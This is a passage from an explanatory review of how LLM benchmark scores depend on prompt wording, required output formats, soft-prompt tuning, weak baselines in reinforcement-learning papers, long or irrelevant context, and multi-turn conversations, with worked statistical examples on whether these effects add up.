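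On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities a model gave the answer options. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by that method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation above 3 points, so the range is probably 1.7.) The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

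Sclar and colleagues also ranked options by probability when they found the 76-point difference. The most probable letter may not match the answer the model would write if it could reply freely, so some of those 76 points may be scoring loss.

Rule-based scoring can also avoid the problem. On competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues used rules that simplify expressions and check whether they are equivalent, and the results were about as stable as those from the language-model judge.

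They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average scores, but their human check shows that whether a model gets a given question right can still depend on the template. People marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, which removes most of the scoring loss. On 27% of the questions, a model's reply was right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPT-4.1-mini on the mathematics questions, where lucky guesses are rare, the figure was 32%. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next word. As in Sadrieh's tests, the changes largely cancel out in the averages.

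Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, seem to find the opposite. They changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 symbols such as "#", "&" and a line break. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Scores for a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model were no steadier. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

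Both studies can be right because they report different measures. Hua and colleagues report the standard deviation over 12 sensible wordings, while Su and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst of 30 separators, many of which nobody would choose. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. A typical separator did it little harm, but the question mark lowered its score sharply and alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

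GPT-4o's score may have dropped to 33% because it chose wrong options or because the scorer misread its replies. Some evidence points to a real effect on the models. In a dictionary lookup task, good separators directed more of the model's attention to the words it needed. Naming the separator in the prompt also raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14 points, though this could have improved the layout of the replies as well as their content. Having people grade the replies for the worst separators would show how much each cause contributed to the drop.

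### Does structured output harm reasoning?

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in JSON, a layout of named fields such as {"answer": 16}. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, in which a program blocks any token (a word or part of one) that would break the layout.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. The order of the fields also affected accuracy. A model writes from left to right, so if "answer" comes before "reason", it gives its answer before it has written any reasoning. When the model answered freely and a second step converted the answer to the required format, accuracy hardly fell for most models.

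The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair. The objection has some force, because switching from free text to enforced JSON changes the prompt and the decoder together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, therefore separated the two. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON and three other formats. The accuracies below count a right answer whether or not the reply follows the format:

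| Condition | Replies in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement made far more replies valid but did not increase the number of correct ones. Since accuracy was scored regardless of layout, most of the 4.2 points should be format loss.

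Lee and colleagues first used fixed rules to extract the mathematics answers, and found that requiring a format lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points. The rules rejected some correct answers, such as "864" when the listed answer was "864 in²". With a language model as judge instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss had come from the scorer.

Enforcing a layout reduces scores only slightly on average, but some models lose much more. When the models had to answer the mathematics questions in JSON, enforcement lowered the scores of three of the six by a further 6 to 11 points. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced XML, a layout built from tags. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes such cases as *wrong answer, valid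 schema* and argues that models below 3 billion parameters are especially at risk because following the layout takes up more of their capacity. If every reply is valid, the systematic and true scores are equal, so only a comparison with free replies can reveal the loss.

Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) gained 1 to 3 points on average when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. The gains came mostly on logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have made the models work more systematically. Requesting a format therefore doesn't always lower scores, though three models are too few to establish how common such losses are among current models.

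Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and expected format stay the same. Their proof holds the model's reasoning fixed and considers only the final answer. Suppose that, after its reasoning, a model would write "16" with probability 0.6, "sixteen" with probability 0.3 and "8" with probability 0.1. If the format allows only digits, the decoder blocks "sixteen" and rescales the rest, so the probability of "16" rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Blocking invalid answers never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the format permits.

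But the proof counts "sixteen" as wrong. A person would accept it, and by that standard accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The proof therefore shows that enforcement can't increase the combined loss from scoring and format for a fixed piece of reasoning, but not that it leaves the model's underlying accuracy unchanged. This is one reason Lee and colleagues, who accept right answers in any layout, can find a small drop in accuracy while Nguyen and colleagues, who require an exact match, find gains. Another is that enforcement can change the reasoning when the reasoning has to fit inside a JSON field.

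Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that where a model reasons matters more than whether the decoder enforces the output layout. In one task, the model takes the last letter of each of four names and joins them. Qwen3.5-9B got 77% right when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 92% when it reasoned freely and put only its answer in JSON. The decoder enforced the layout both times. Most of the other Qwen models in that comparison also did better with free reasoning, though Qwen3-8B did slightly worse.

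Their largest gains from constraints, up to 17 points, came from requiring the answer to have the right number of letters as well as the right layout. Requiring the right number of letters is useful in an application, but it gives the model a partial check on its answer, so an evaluator who uses it in a reference condition should count it as help.

Together, these studies support Tam and colleagues' finding that a required format can harm reasoning, but they attribute most of the harm to the request for the format and the loss of space to reason, and usually less to blocking tokens. Lee and colleagues found that structured replies were often shorter than free ones, and that right answers were most likely to become wrong when the format greatly shortened or lengthened the reply. Letting the model reason before it wrote the structured answer removed nearly all the loss on reasoning tasks.

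Answering freely and then reformatting also recovers most of the loss, so it is a natural reference condition, but it may do more than change the layout. In Lee and colleagues' tests on GPQA Diamond, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after reformatting than with free replies alone. Reformatting alone can't correct a wrong answer, and the second step showed the model the question again, so it probably acted partly as another attempt. Some of the gain may also come from correct free replies that were marked wrong. Either way, the difference between the reformatted score and the ordinary structured score would overstate how much the format hides.

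### Soft prompts as a reference condition

The problem is worse for base models, which have not been trained to follow format instructions. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes one that wrote "C", a wrong option, and then explained why C was wrong. A scorer that reads only the first letter would record a reasoning error, even though the output was a plausible continuation of the text, such as a teacher's worked solution. The usual remedy is to fully train the model to follow instructions, but this is expensive and may change what the model can do.

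*Soft-prompt tuning* is a much smaller intervention that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. The evaluator places a few extra vectors in front of the question and trains them to make the answers in the benchmark's training set more probable. Erkan and colleagues use ten vectors, or about 40,000 numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. They train the vectors for about 80 steps on about 640 examples, which takes a minute and a half.

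They then measure knowledge and format-following separately. *Knowledge accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right, regardless of format. For multiple-choice questions, they check which option the model assigns the highest probability. For open questions, a judge model checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply. *Format-following accuracy* is the share of replies with the right layout, whether or not the answer is correct. During tuning, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 steps to learn and open formats about 80, so they stop tuning at 80.

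The flat knowledge curve is their evidence that the vectors teach only the format. It also shows that the gain from tuning mostly measures scoring loss. In the example with 100 replies, tuning would raise the score from 45% towards 65% by putting right answers into the required layout, but not to the 80% that the model could get when answering freely. An evaluator therefore still needs free replies to measure format loss.

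The check is weak on open questions because a base model may ramble before tuning, and the judge gives credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply. The looping reply to the seashell question contains both 16 and 8, so it would get credit for either. After tuning, replies are short and usually contain one answer. If losing this accidental credit cancelled out a real gain in skill, the curve would still be flat. Evaluators could test for this by tuning the vectors on one subject and measuring the score on another with the same format. A gain that carries over to the new subject is more likely to come from the format.

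Soft prompts can learn subject knowledge from their training data, as *Soft Prompt Tuning for Augmenting Dense Retrieval with Large Language Models* (2023) reports for soft prompts trained to help models write search queries. This is less likely with Erkan's method because it uses few vectors and training steps, but an evaluator who uses more of either should repeat the check.

Tuning can also lower a score. In tests on models that handle images and text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that a soft prompt of eight vectors cut the score on one dataset from 27.6 to 5.9. The best number of vectors varied between datasets. A tuned score below the untuned one means the tuning failed, so evaluators should always include a run with no soft prompt.

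### Counting vectors as a distance

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) defines the *conditional distance* between a model and a behaviour as the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the model's error on a task below a chosen threshold. A behaviour that needs only one vector is close to what the model already does, while one that needs fifty requires the prompt to supply much more information. Most tasks have no natural threshold, so Nordby mainly measures *conditional saturation*, the number of vectors at which performance stops improving.

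One test tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a small open model, by using a soft prompt to make it predict ordinary web text again. Its prediction error was 2.334 with no soft prompt, 2.296 with a soft prompt of 16 vectors and 2.294 with 64. The first 16 vectors accounted for 94% of the improvement, so the gains had nearly levelled off by then.

The number of soft-prompt vectors needed to restore a model's ability indicates how hard that ability is to recover, which a score can't measure. Two prompts may both hide 20 points of a model's ability, but restoring them might take one vector in one case and thirty in the other. An ordinary user seems more likely to stumble on the ability in the first case, though no soft prompt corresponds to words a user could type.

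It is less clear that the count measures distance well in practice. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) trained soft prompts of different lengths on three tasks and found no significant correlation between length and final performance. Even the shortest prompt may be enough for tasks like those, and the count would then be little help in telling which task is harder to elicit. Training can also get stuck. A prompt with eight vectors should in principle do at least about as well as one with two, but the image tests show that it can do much worse. An evaluator who needs ten vectors to reach the threshold might have needed only three with better training, so the measured distance is an upper limit on the true one. Each vector also holds thousands of numbers, so a long soft prompt may be teaching the behaviour instead of revealing it.

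### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

Points lost in scoring can also make training look more effective than it is. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some of its attempts, usually the successful ones. In 2025, several papers reported large gains in mathematics from surprisingly poor rewards. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported that after training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

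Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven such papers with figures published elsewhere. Most of the papers had given the original model too low a score, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original did in a proper test. *Spurious Rewards* started from about 49% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had measured the same model at 64.3% with a simple standard prompt, and two other papers found about 64%. The table shows how much of each gain is left if the model really started at 64.3%:

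| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer to a single problem | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 1.1 |

On the reported figures, random rewards achieve about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but less than half when the higher starting score is used. The last row is the most informative, because rewarding format alone improves the score almost exactly as much as using the standard prompt with no training.

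The calculation assumes that the trained models would gain nothing from a better test. A reader of the study's version on the forum LessWrong, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, objected that a better setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, which would leave the original gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting all the models in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, none of the papers had released its trained models. The trained models seem unlikely to gain the full 15 points, since training had probably already fixed many of their formatting errors. But the comparison doesn't show how much they would gain, so it is better evidence that the reported gains are unreliable than that they are false.

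A baseline can also be too weak for reasons other than format. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that papers may give the trained model a larger budget than the original. Training can also teach a model to guess when it used to give no answer, which raises the score if the scorer counts no answer as wrong. Some gains from strange rewards may still be real but depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* reported that these rewards often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task.

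Soft prompts allow a fairer comparison. An evaluator with access to both models could tune a soft prompt of ten vectors for each, using the same examples and number of steps, and then compare their scores. If most of the trained model's lead disappeared, that would mean the training had mainly taught it the answer format.

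## Surrounding context

Irrelevant text around a question can lower a model's score even when the question's wording and answer format stay the same. To measure that loss, an evaluator keeps the question and everything needed to answer it fixed, varies the surrounding text, and compares each result with the result for the same question on its own.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly when the prompt contains only the question, and 144 when forty pages of an unrelated contract come first, a loss of 8 percentage points. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the 95% interval for the loss would be about 8 points either way and would barely include zero, so the loss could be due to chance. If they came from the same questions, and the contract turned 24 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either way and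 exclude zero.

Long prompts also tend to contain harder problems, which can make length look more harmful than it is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on logical proofs whose context contains only what the proof needs, so longer proofs come with longer contexts. In the first version of the data, a regression attributed nearly all the performance loss to context length and almost none to proof depth. When the study then used proofs of different depths within the same context, length and depth had comparable effects (coefficients of −0.54 and −0.36).

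The kind of filler also affects performance. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded prompts to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists. Some models were barely affected, but others did much worse, especially with English text. An evaluator who tries only one filler may therefore mistake the effect of that filler for an effect of length.

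### Planted facts

A common test of long contexts, called needle in a haystack, hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Like the test with invented botanists, it measures recovery, but the known quantity is in the prompt instead of the model's weights. If the model reports 97 of 100 planted facts, recovery is 97%. The facts should be impossible to guess, such as random passwords. The evaluator can check this by measuring the blank, which is the model's score on the same questions with the facts left out.

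High recovery shows that the model can find a fact, but most tasks also require using it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured both on the same problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt and its question at the end, with essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure.

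With filler extending the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy was 24 points lower. In another task, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. About 7,000 tokens cut its accuracy from 96% to 37%, but its recital score fell by only 8 points. Failure to find the numbers would therefore explain at most 8 of the 59 points lost, assuming the model finds them as reliably when solving the problem as when told to recite them. Reciting and solving were tested in separate runs, so the results can't confirm that assumption.

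### Length without distraction

The essays might distract the model as well as lengthen the prompt, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and 7 on GSM8K. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between them. Llama lost 20 to 50 points across the four tasks, and Mistral-7B lost 8 to 34.

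Masking sometimes hurt performance more than spaces did, although it removes more distraction. On a programming test, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and 19 with spaces. The models had probably seen few gaps like those left by masking in training, and Du and colleagues also suspect that training leaves models with a bias about position. To check that the distance between the evidence and the question wasn't the whole explanation, they moved the two together and put all the spaces before them. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. This is good evidence that longer input alone can hurt these two small models. But thousands of consecutive spaces are also a very unusual input, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of unfamiliar input.

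The spaces mostly lowered scores less for larger closed models. GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and at most 8.5 points on GSM8K, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82% to 15%, but lost knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, because 15% is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Refusals or replies that the scorer couldn't read are a better explanation, and Du and colleagues mention that closed models sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. Their table also gives Claude identical results on two tasks, which looks like a copying error.

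They also showed that much of the lost ability was still available. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Mistral solved 35.5% of the GSM8K problems. When it first recited the problem and then solved it in a fresh, short prompt, it solved 66.7%. Without the essays, it scored 70.6% when answering directly and 76.2% after reciting. Reciting helps a little even when the prompt is short, so the 66.7% should be compared with 76.2%. The long context lowers accuracy by 35 points when the model answers directly but by under 10 when it recites first. An evaluator can use this method on any model that recites accurately, without access to its weights.

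### Irrelevant text and numbers

Researchers have studied irrelevant context since at least 2023, when Freda Shi and colleagues added unnecessary sentences to GSM8K problems. A single added sentence could make a model fail a problem that it had solved without it. Models did better when they were shown worked examples that also contained irrelevant details.

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, used far more text, filling up to 90% of each model's context window with Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles. They tested 13 models, but limits on Anthropic's API kept its three models out of this experiment. The other ten lost an average of 56 points on GSM8K. Gemma-2-27B lost 84 points, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview lost fewer than 4.

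These losses are too large to be due to chance, but they overstate how much the text harmed reasoning. On average, the models gave no answer to about 30% of the questions, often because they repeated themselves until they reached the 2,000-token limit. Those failures could account for up to 30 of the 56 points. Llama-3.1-8B never answered, so its 75-point loss is its whole original score. The prompt also introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", which gave the models a reason to use them. Because context windows differ in size, some models received much more text than others.

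Chatziveroglou and colleagues also added a few details that fitted the story but weren't needed, which lowered scores by an average of 7 points. The missing controls matter more here. Each experiment used a fresh random sample of 56 problems, so for a model that scores around 90%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 11 points either way. The tested model also wrote the extra details itself, so a weak model could have accidentally changed the problem and been marked wrong for correctly answering the changed version. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, had the largest drop in this condition, at 20 points.

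Irrelevant numbers can also influence a model's answer. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked four open models for facts such as the area of Sapporo, after showing them the areas of other places. After allowing for the true answer, they found that models tended to give higher answers when the numbers in the examples were higher. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models.

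They then looked for the same shift inside the models. They fitted a linear formula on other questions to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, and applied it at the question mark that ends the prompt. The predicted quantity also moved with the numbers in the examples. In larger models, less of this shift reached the answer.

This suggests how context might interfere, but it doesn't show that the examples hid anything the models had learned. Takagi and colleagues report correlations, not losses in accuracy. Someone who didn't know Sapporo's area would sensibly guess a number close to the other areas on the list, and smaller models have learned fewer such facts. Repeating the test using only facts that each model gets right without examples would separate suppressed knowledge from reasonable guessing.

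### Shorter reasoning

A better-controlled test on newer models comes from Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*. They gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and after a long passage of Shakespeare. The problems were 400 olympiad mathematics questions and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The figures are percentages correct:

| Model | Mathematics, alone | Mathematics, after Shakespeare | Science, alone | Science, after Shakespeare |
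|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

Several of these losses are small enough that each could be due to chance, but nine of the ten scores fell and none rose. All five models also wrote less reasoning. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b went from about 10,800 tokens of reasoning to 3,700.

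The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly noted that the text was irrelevant and moved on. It reached a first answer almost as late as it did without the plays, but did much less checking afterwards. To test whether the context caused this, they took nearly finished pieces of reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model generate 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" and "maybe" about half as often or less. Since the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the difference must come from the context.

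Less checking probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues had two models reason with Shakespeare in the prompt, then told them to check everything again. When the researchers also removed the play, Gemma's mathematics score rose from 67.0% to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it got without Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose only from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% without Shakespeare. They also fine-tuned a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text. Its reasoning was then almost as long with 32,000 irrelevant tokens as without them, but its accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the fine-tuning.

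Chatziveroglou and colleagues found about the same loss however many steps a problem needed, while Rodionov and colleagues found it mostly on medium and hard problems. The difference may come from how the models failed. A model that loops or doesn't reply gets easy and hard questions wrong alike, but skipping a check of its answer should matter most on problems where its first answer is often wrong.

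### Instructions spread over several turns

Context can also be the earlier part of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the rates and the target in later messages, with at most one piece per turn.

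They compared three conditions. The model got the original instruction in one message, all the pieces in one message as a list, or the pieces over several turns. The list is an important control, because splitting an instruction also rewords it. Another language model played the user. Across 15 models and six tasks, the list scored 95% as well as the original on average, so rewording did little harm. Over several turns, the models lost 39% of their original score. (This is a share of the score, not percentage points.) Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were:

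| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

To see whether the models had become less able or less dependable, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each condition. For each instruction, *aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Two models that both average 60% can look completely different on these measures:

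| | Every instruction succeeds in 6 of 10 runs | 60% of instructions always succeed and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Aptitude | 100 | 60 |
| Unreliability | 100 | 0 |

Moving from one message to several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, so in most cases the models could still do the task but did it less often. The loss is 39% for someone who has only one conversation, but closer to 16% for an evaluator who allows ten attempts and measures the model's best performance. Suppression therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed, as it does with Access@k, which counts the best of several wordings.

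The two measures make the loss of ability look small, though. Four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong, and on those, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. If the chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every instruction, aptitude would hardly change. So the 16% drop is better evidence that the model can still succeed within a few retries, and the typical conversation could be much worse than that figure suggests.

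Some of the loss also occurs because the task has changed. The first message about the snowball fight doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer, so the best reply is to ask for more. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too much. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise argues that the problem comes from the interaction between user and model rather than from missing capability.

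One of Laban and colleagues' extra conditions comes closer to testing context alone. After the whole conversation, the user repeats all the pieces in a final message. This gives the model all the information in one place, as in the list condition, so the main difference is the earlier conversation. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list alone, 59.1% over several turns and 76.6% with the final message, which recovers about 55% of the loss. The remaining 14 points are a reasonable estimate of how much of the model's ability the earlier conversation hides, but may be too low because the model also had chances to answer correctly during that conversation.

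Earlier turns do much less harm when they are complete. In Rodionov and colleagues' study, one previous exchange about an unrelated problem lowered the five models' scores by 0 to 8 points. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's scores also didn't drop when Laban and colleagues had them translate a document two sentences at a time, because each new piece only added to the work already done. Scores seem to fall most when a model has to revise an answer it based on incomplete information.

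### Retests on newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also found losses of at least 31% in its models before training. Training them on their own output closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the list and the several-turn condition, though the smallest model got worse at single messages. Because the models learned from their own output, this supports the view that they already had most of the ability.

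Training models not to answer too early also helps. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models both for correct answers and for abstaining when they couldn't yet answer. Performance on Laban and colleagues' tasks improved from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

Other recent results vary widely between models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded into conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them over several turns, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn score. *MIRAGE* (2026) varied the state of a conversation in which an assistant had to use earlier evidence. Its measure of degradation was 3.4% for GPT-5, 11.8% for Claude Haiku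 4.5 and between 43% and 100% for five open models. However, the two closed models could look up the evidence with tools, which may explain part of the gap.

A model's score can fall in later turns for reasons other than context. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score from an AI judge fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but follow-up questions may be harder to answer well. To separate difficulty from the effect of context, an evaluator could put the follow-up and all the facts it depends on into a single message and see how much of the 16-point loss remained.

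Irrelevant text seems to lower scores much less than it used to. Most models in Chatziveroglou and colleagues' study lost 40 points or more, while nine of the ten losses in Rodionov and colleagues' table are below 10 points. Part of the difference probably comes from test design, since the earlier study presented the irrelevant text as possibly useful and cut replies off at 2,000 tokens. The loss from spreading instructions over several turns has shrunk less, from 39% to 33%, under what appears to be the same design.

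## Do the effects add up?

Most of the studies in the last two sections changed one thing at a time, but real prompts often combine several changes, such as a demand for JSON and a long document. Adding up the separate effects requires assumptions that often fail for language models. If demanding JSON lowers a score by 5 points and a long document lowers it by 8, the two together may not lower it by 13. The correction based on planted facts uses similarly simple arithmetic, and its assumptions often fail too.

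### Four assumptions

1. *Linearity.* The expected score rises in a straight line with the amount of capability: score = blank + slope × amount.
2. *Equivalence.* Added capability raises the score at the same rate as capability the model already had.
3. *Uniformity.* The prompt has the same effect on every question, whether that means hiding the same fraction of what the model knows or taking away the same number of logits.
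4. *Additivity.* On a stated scale, two changes together have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects.

The correction from planted facts needs linearity, equivalence and uniformity. Summing separate losses needs additivity.

Linearity is a safe assumption when "amount" means the share of questions the model can do. If half of a test's questions are planted and half are unplanted, its score must be halfway between the scores on the two kinds. But linearity fails when a question needs several pieces of knowledge. Suppose a prompt lets the model recall each fact it knows 60% of the time, independently of the others. A model that knows every fact will then answer 36% of the questions that need two facts and 22% of those that need three. An evaluator who measured a recovery of 0.60 on single facts and applied it to the three-fact questions would conclude that the model can do only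 36% of them (0.216 / 0.60), when it can do them all.

Even if a change to the prompt has the same effect on every question, the average may not show it. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, and a rigid format lowers each chance by exactly one logit. The average falls from 74.5% to 62.1%, which is only 0.58 logits. If a long document lowers each chance by another logit, the average falls to 52.5%. Adding the two average losses in logits would have predicted 47.9%, so the averages show an interaction between format and document that doesn't exist on any question.

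### A two-by-two test

Testing additivity takes at least four scores. Suppose three of them are known:

| | No added context | Added context |
|---|---|---|
| Clean format | 90% | 70% |
| Rigid format | 80% | ? |

The format alone lowers the score from 90% by 10 points, and the context alone lowers it by 20, so adding the effects in points predicts 60% for both together. In logits, the clean prompt's score is 2.20, the format lowers it by 0.81 and the context lowers it by 1.35, which predicts 0.04, or 51%. If the observed score is 40%, both predictions are too high, the first by 20 points and the second by 0.44 logits.

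Interactions are harder to measure than single losses because their error comes from four scores instead of two. With 200 separate questions for each score, the 95% interval around the 20-point shortfall is about 12 points either way, so she can reject additivity in points. But the 0.44 logits have a standard error of 0.36, so the same data are compatible with additivity in logits. She would need about 520 questions per score to reject that, though usually fewer if she asked the same questions in all four conditions.

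Suppose the 10% of questions that fail under the clean prompt also fail under the other prompts. The rigid format alone makes another 10% fail and the added context alone another 20%, so at most 40% of the questions fail under one change or the other. With both changes, 60% fail. At least 20% of the questions, matching the 20-point shortfall, must therefore fail only when the two changes occur together, and an evaluator who tested one change at a time would miss them.

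### Changing the scale

Expressed as error rates, the same four scores are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The format doubles the error rate, the context triples it, and both together multiply it by six. On a log scale, the effects therefore add exactly, with no interaction.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned in a 1978 paper about memory experiments that an interaction that can be removed by stretching or squeezing the scale is weak evidence about the underlying ability, unless the researcher knows how the score relates to that ability. Fitting one table is also weak evidence for a scale, which has to predict new results. The log error scale fits the example perfectly, but it can't hold in general. On a harder test, where the model already misses 20% of the questions with the clean prompt, six times the errors would be 120%.

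Changing the scale can't remove a reversal. Suppose the rigid format lowers the score from 90% to 80% without the added context but raises it from 70% to 75% with the context. Any sensible scale keeps higher scores above lower ones, so the format will still hurt in the first case and help in the second.

Some tables have no reversals and still can't be made additive. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out conditions under which the order of the results alone allows an additive scale. This invented table breaks one of them:

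| Accuracy (%) | No document | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90 | 82 | 65 |
| JSON | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| XML | 70 | 55 | 50 |

Plain text always scores highest and XML lowest, and longer documents always lower the score. Plain text with a short document (82) beats JSON with no document (80), so on an additive scale, switching from plain text to JSON must lower the score more than adding the short document does. JSON with a long document (60) beats XML with a short one (55), so switching from JSON to XML must lower the score more than replacing the short document with the long one. Together, these mean that switching from plain text to XML must lower the score more than adding the long document does, so plain text with the long document should beat XML with no document. But plain text with the long document scores 65 and XML with no document scores 70, so the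 effects can't add up on any scale.

This check, called double cancellation, needs at least three formats and three contexts. It also needs precise scores, because the argument here depends on gaps as small as 2 points.

### Single features of a format

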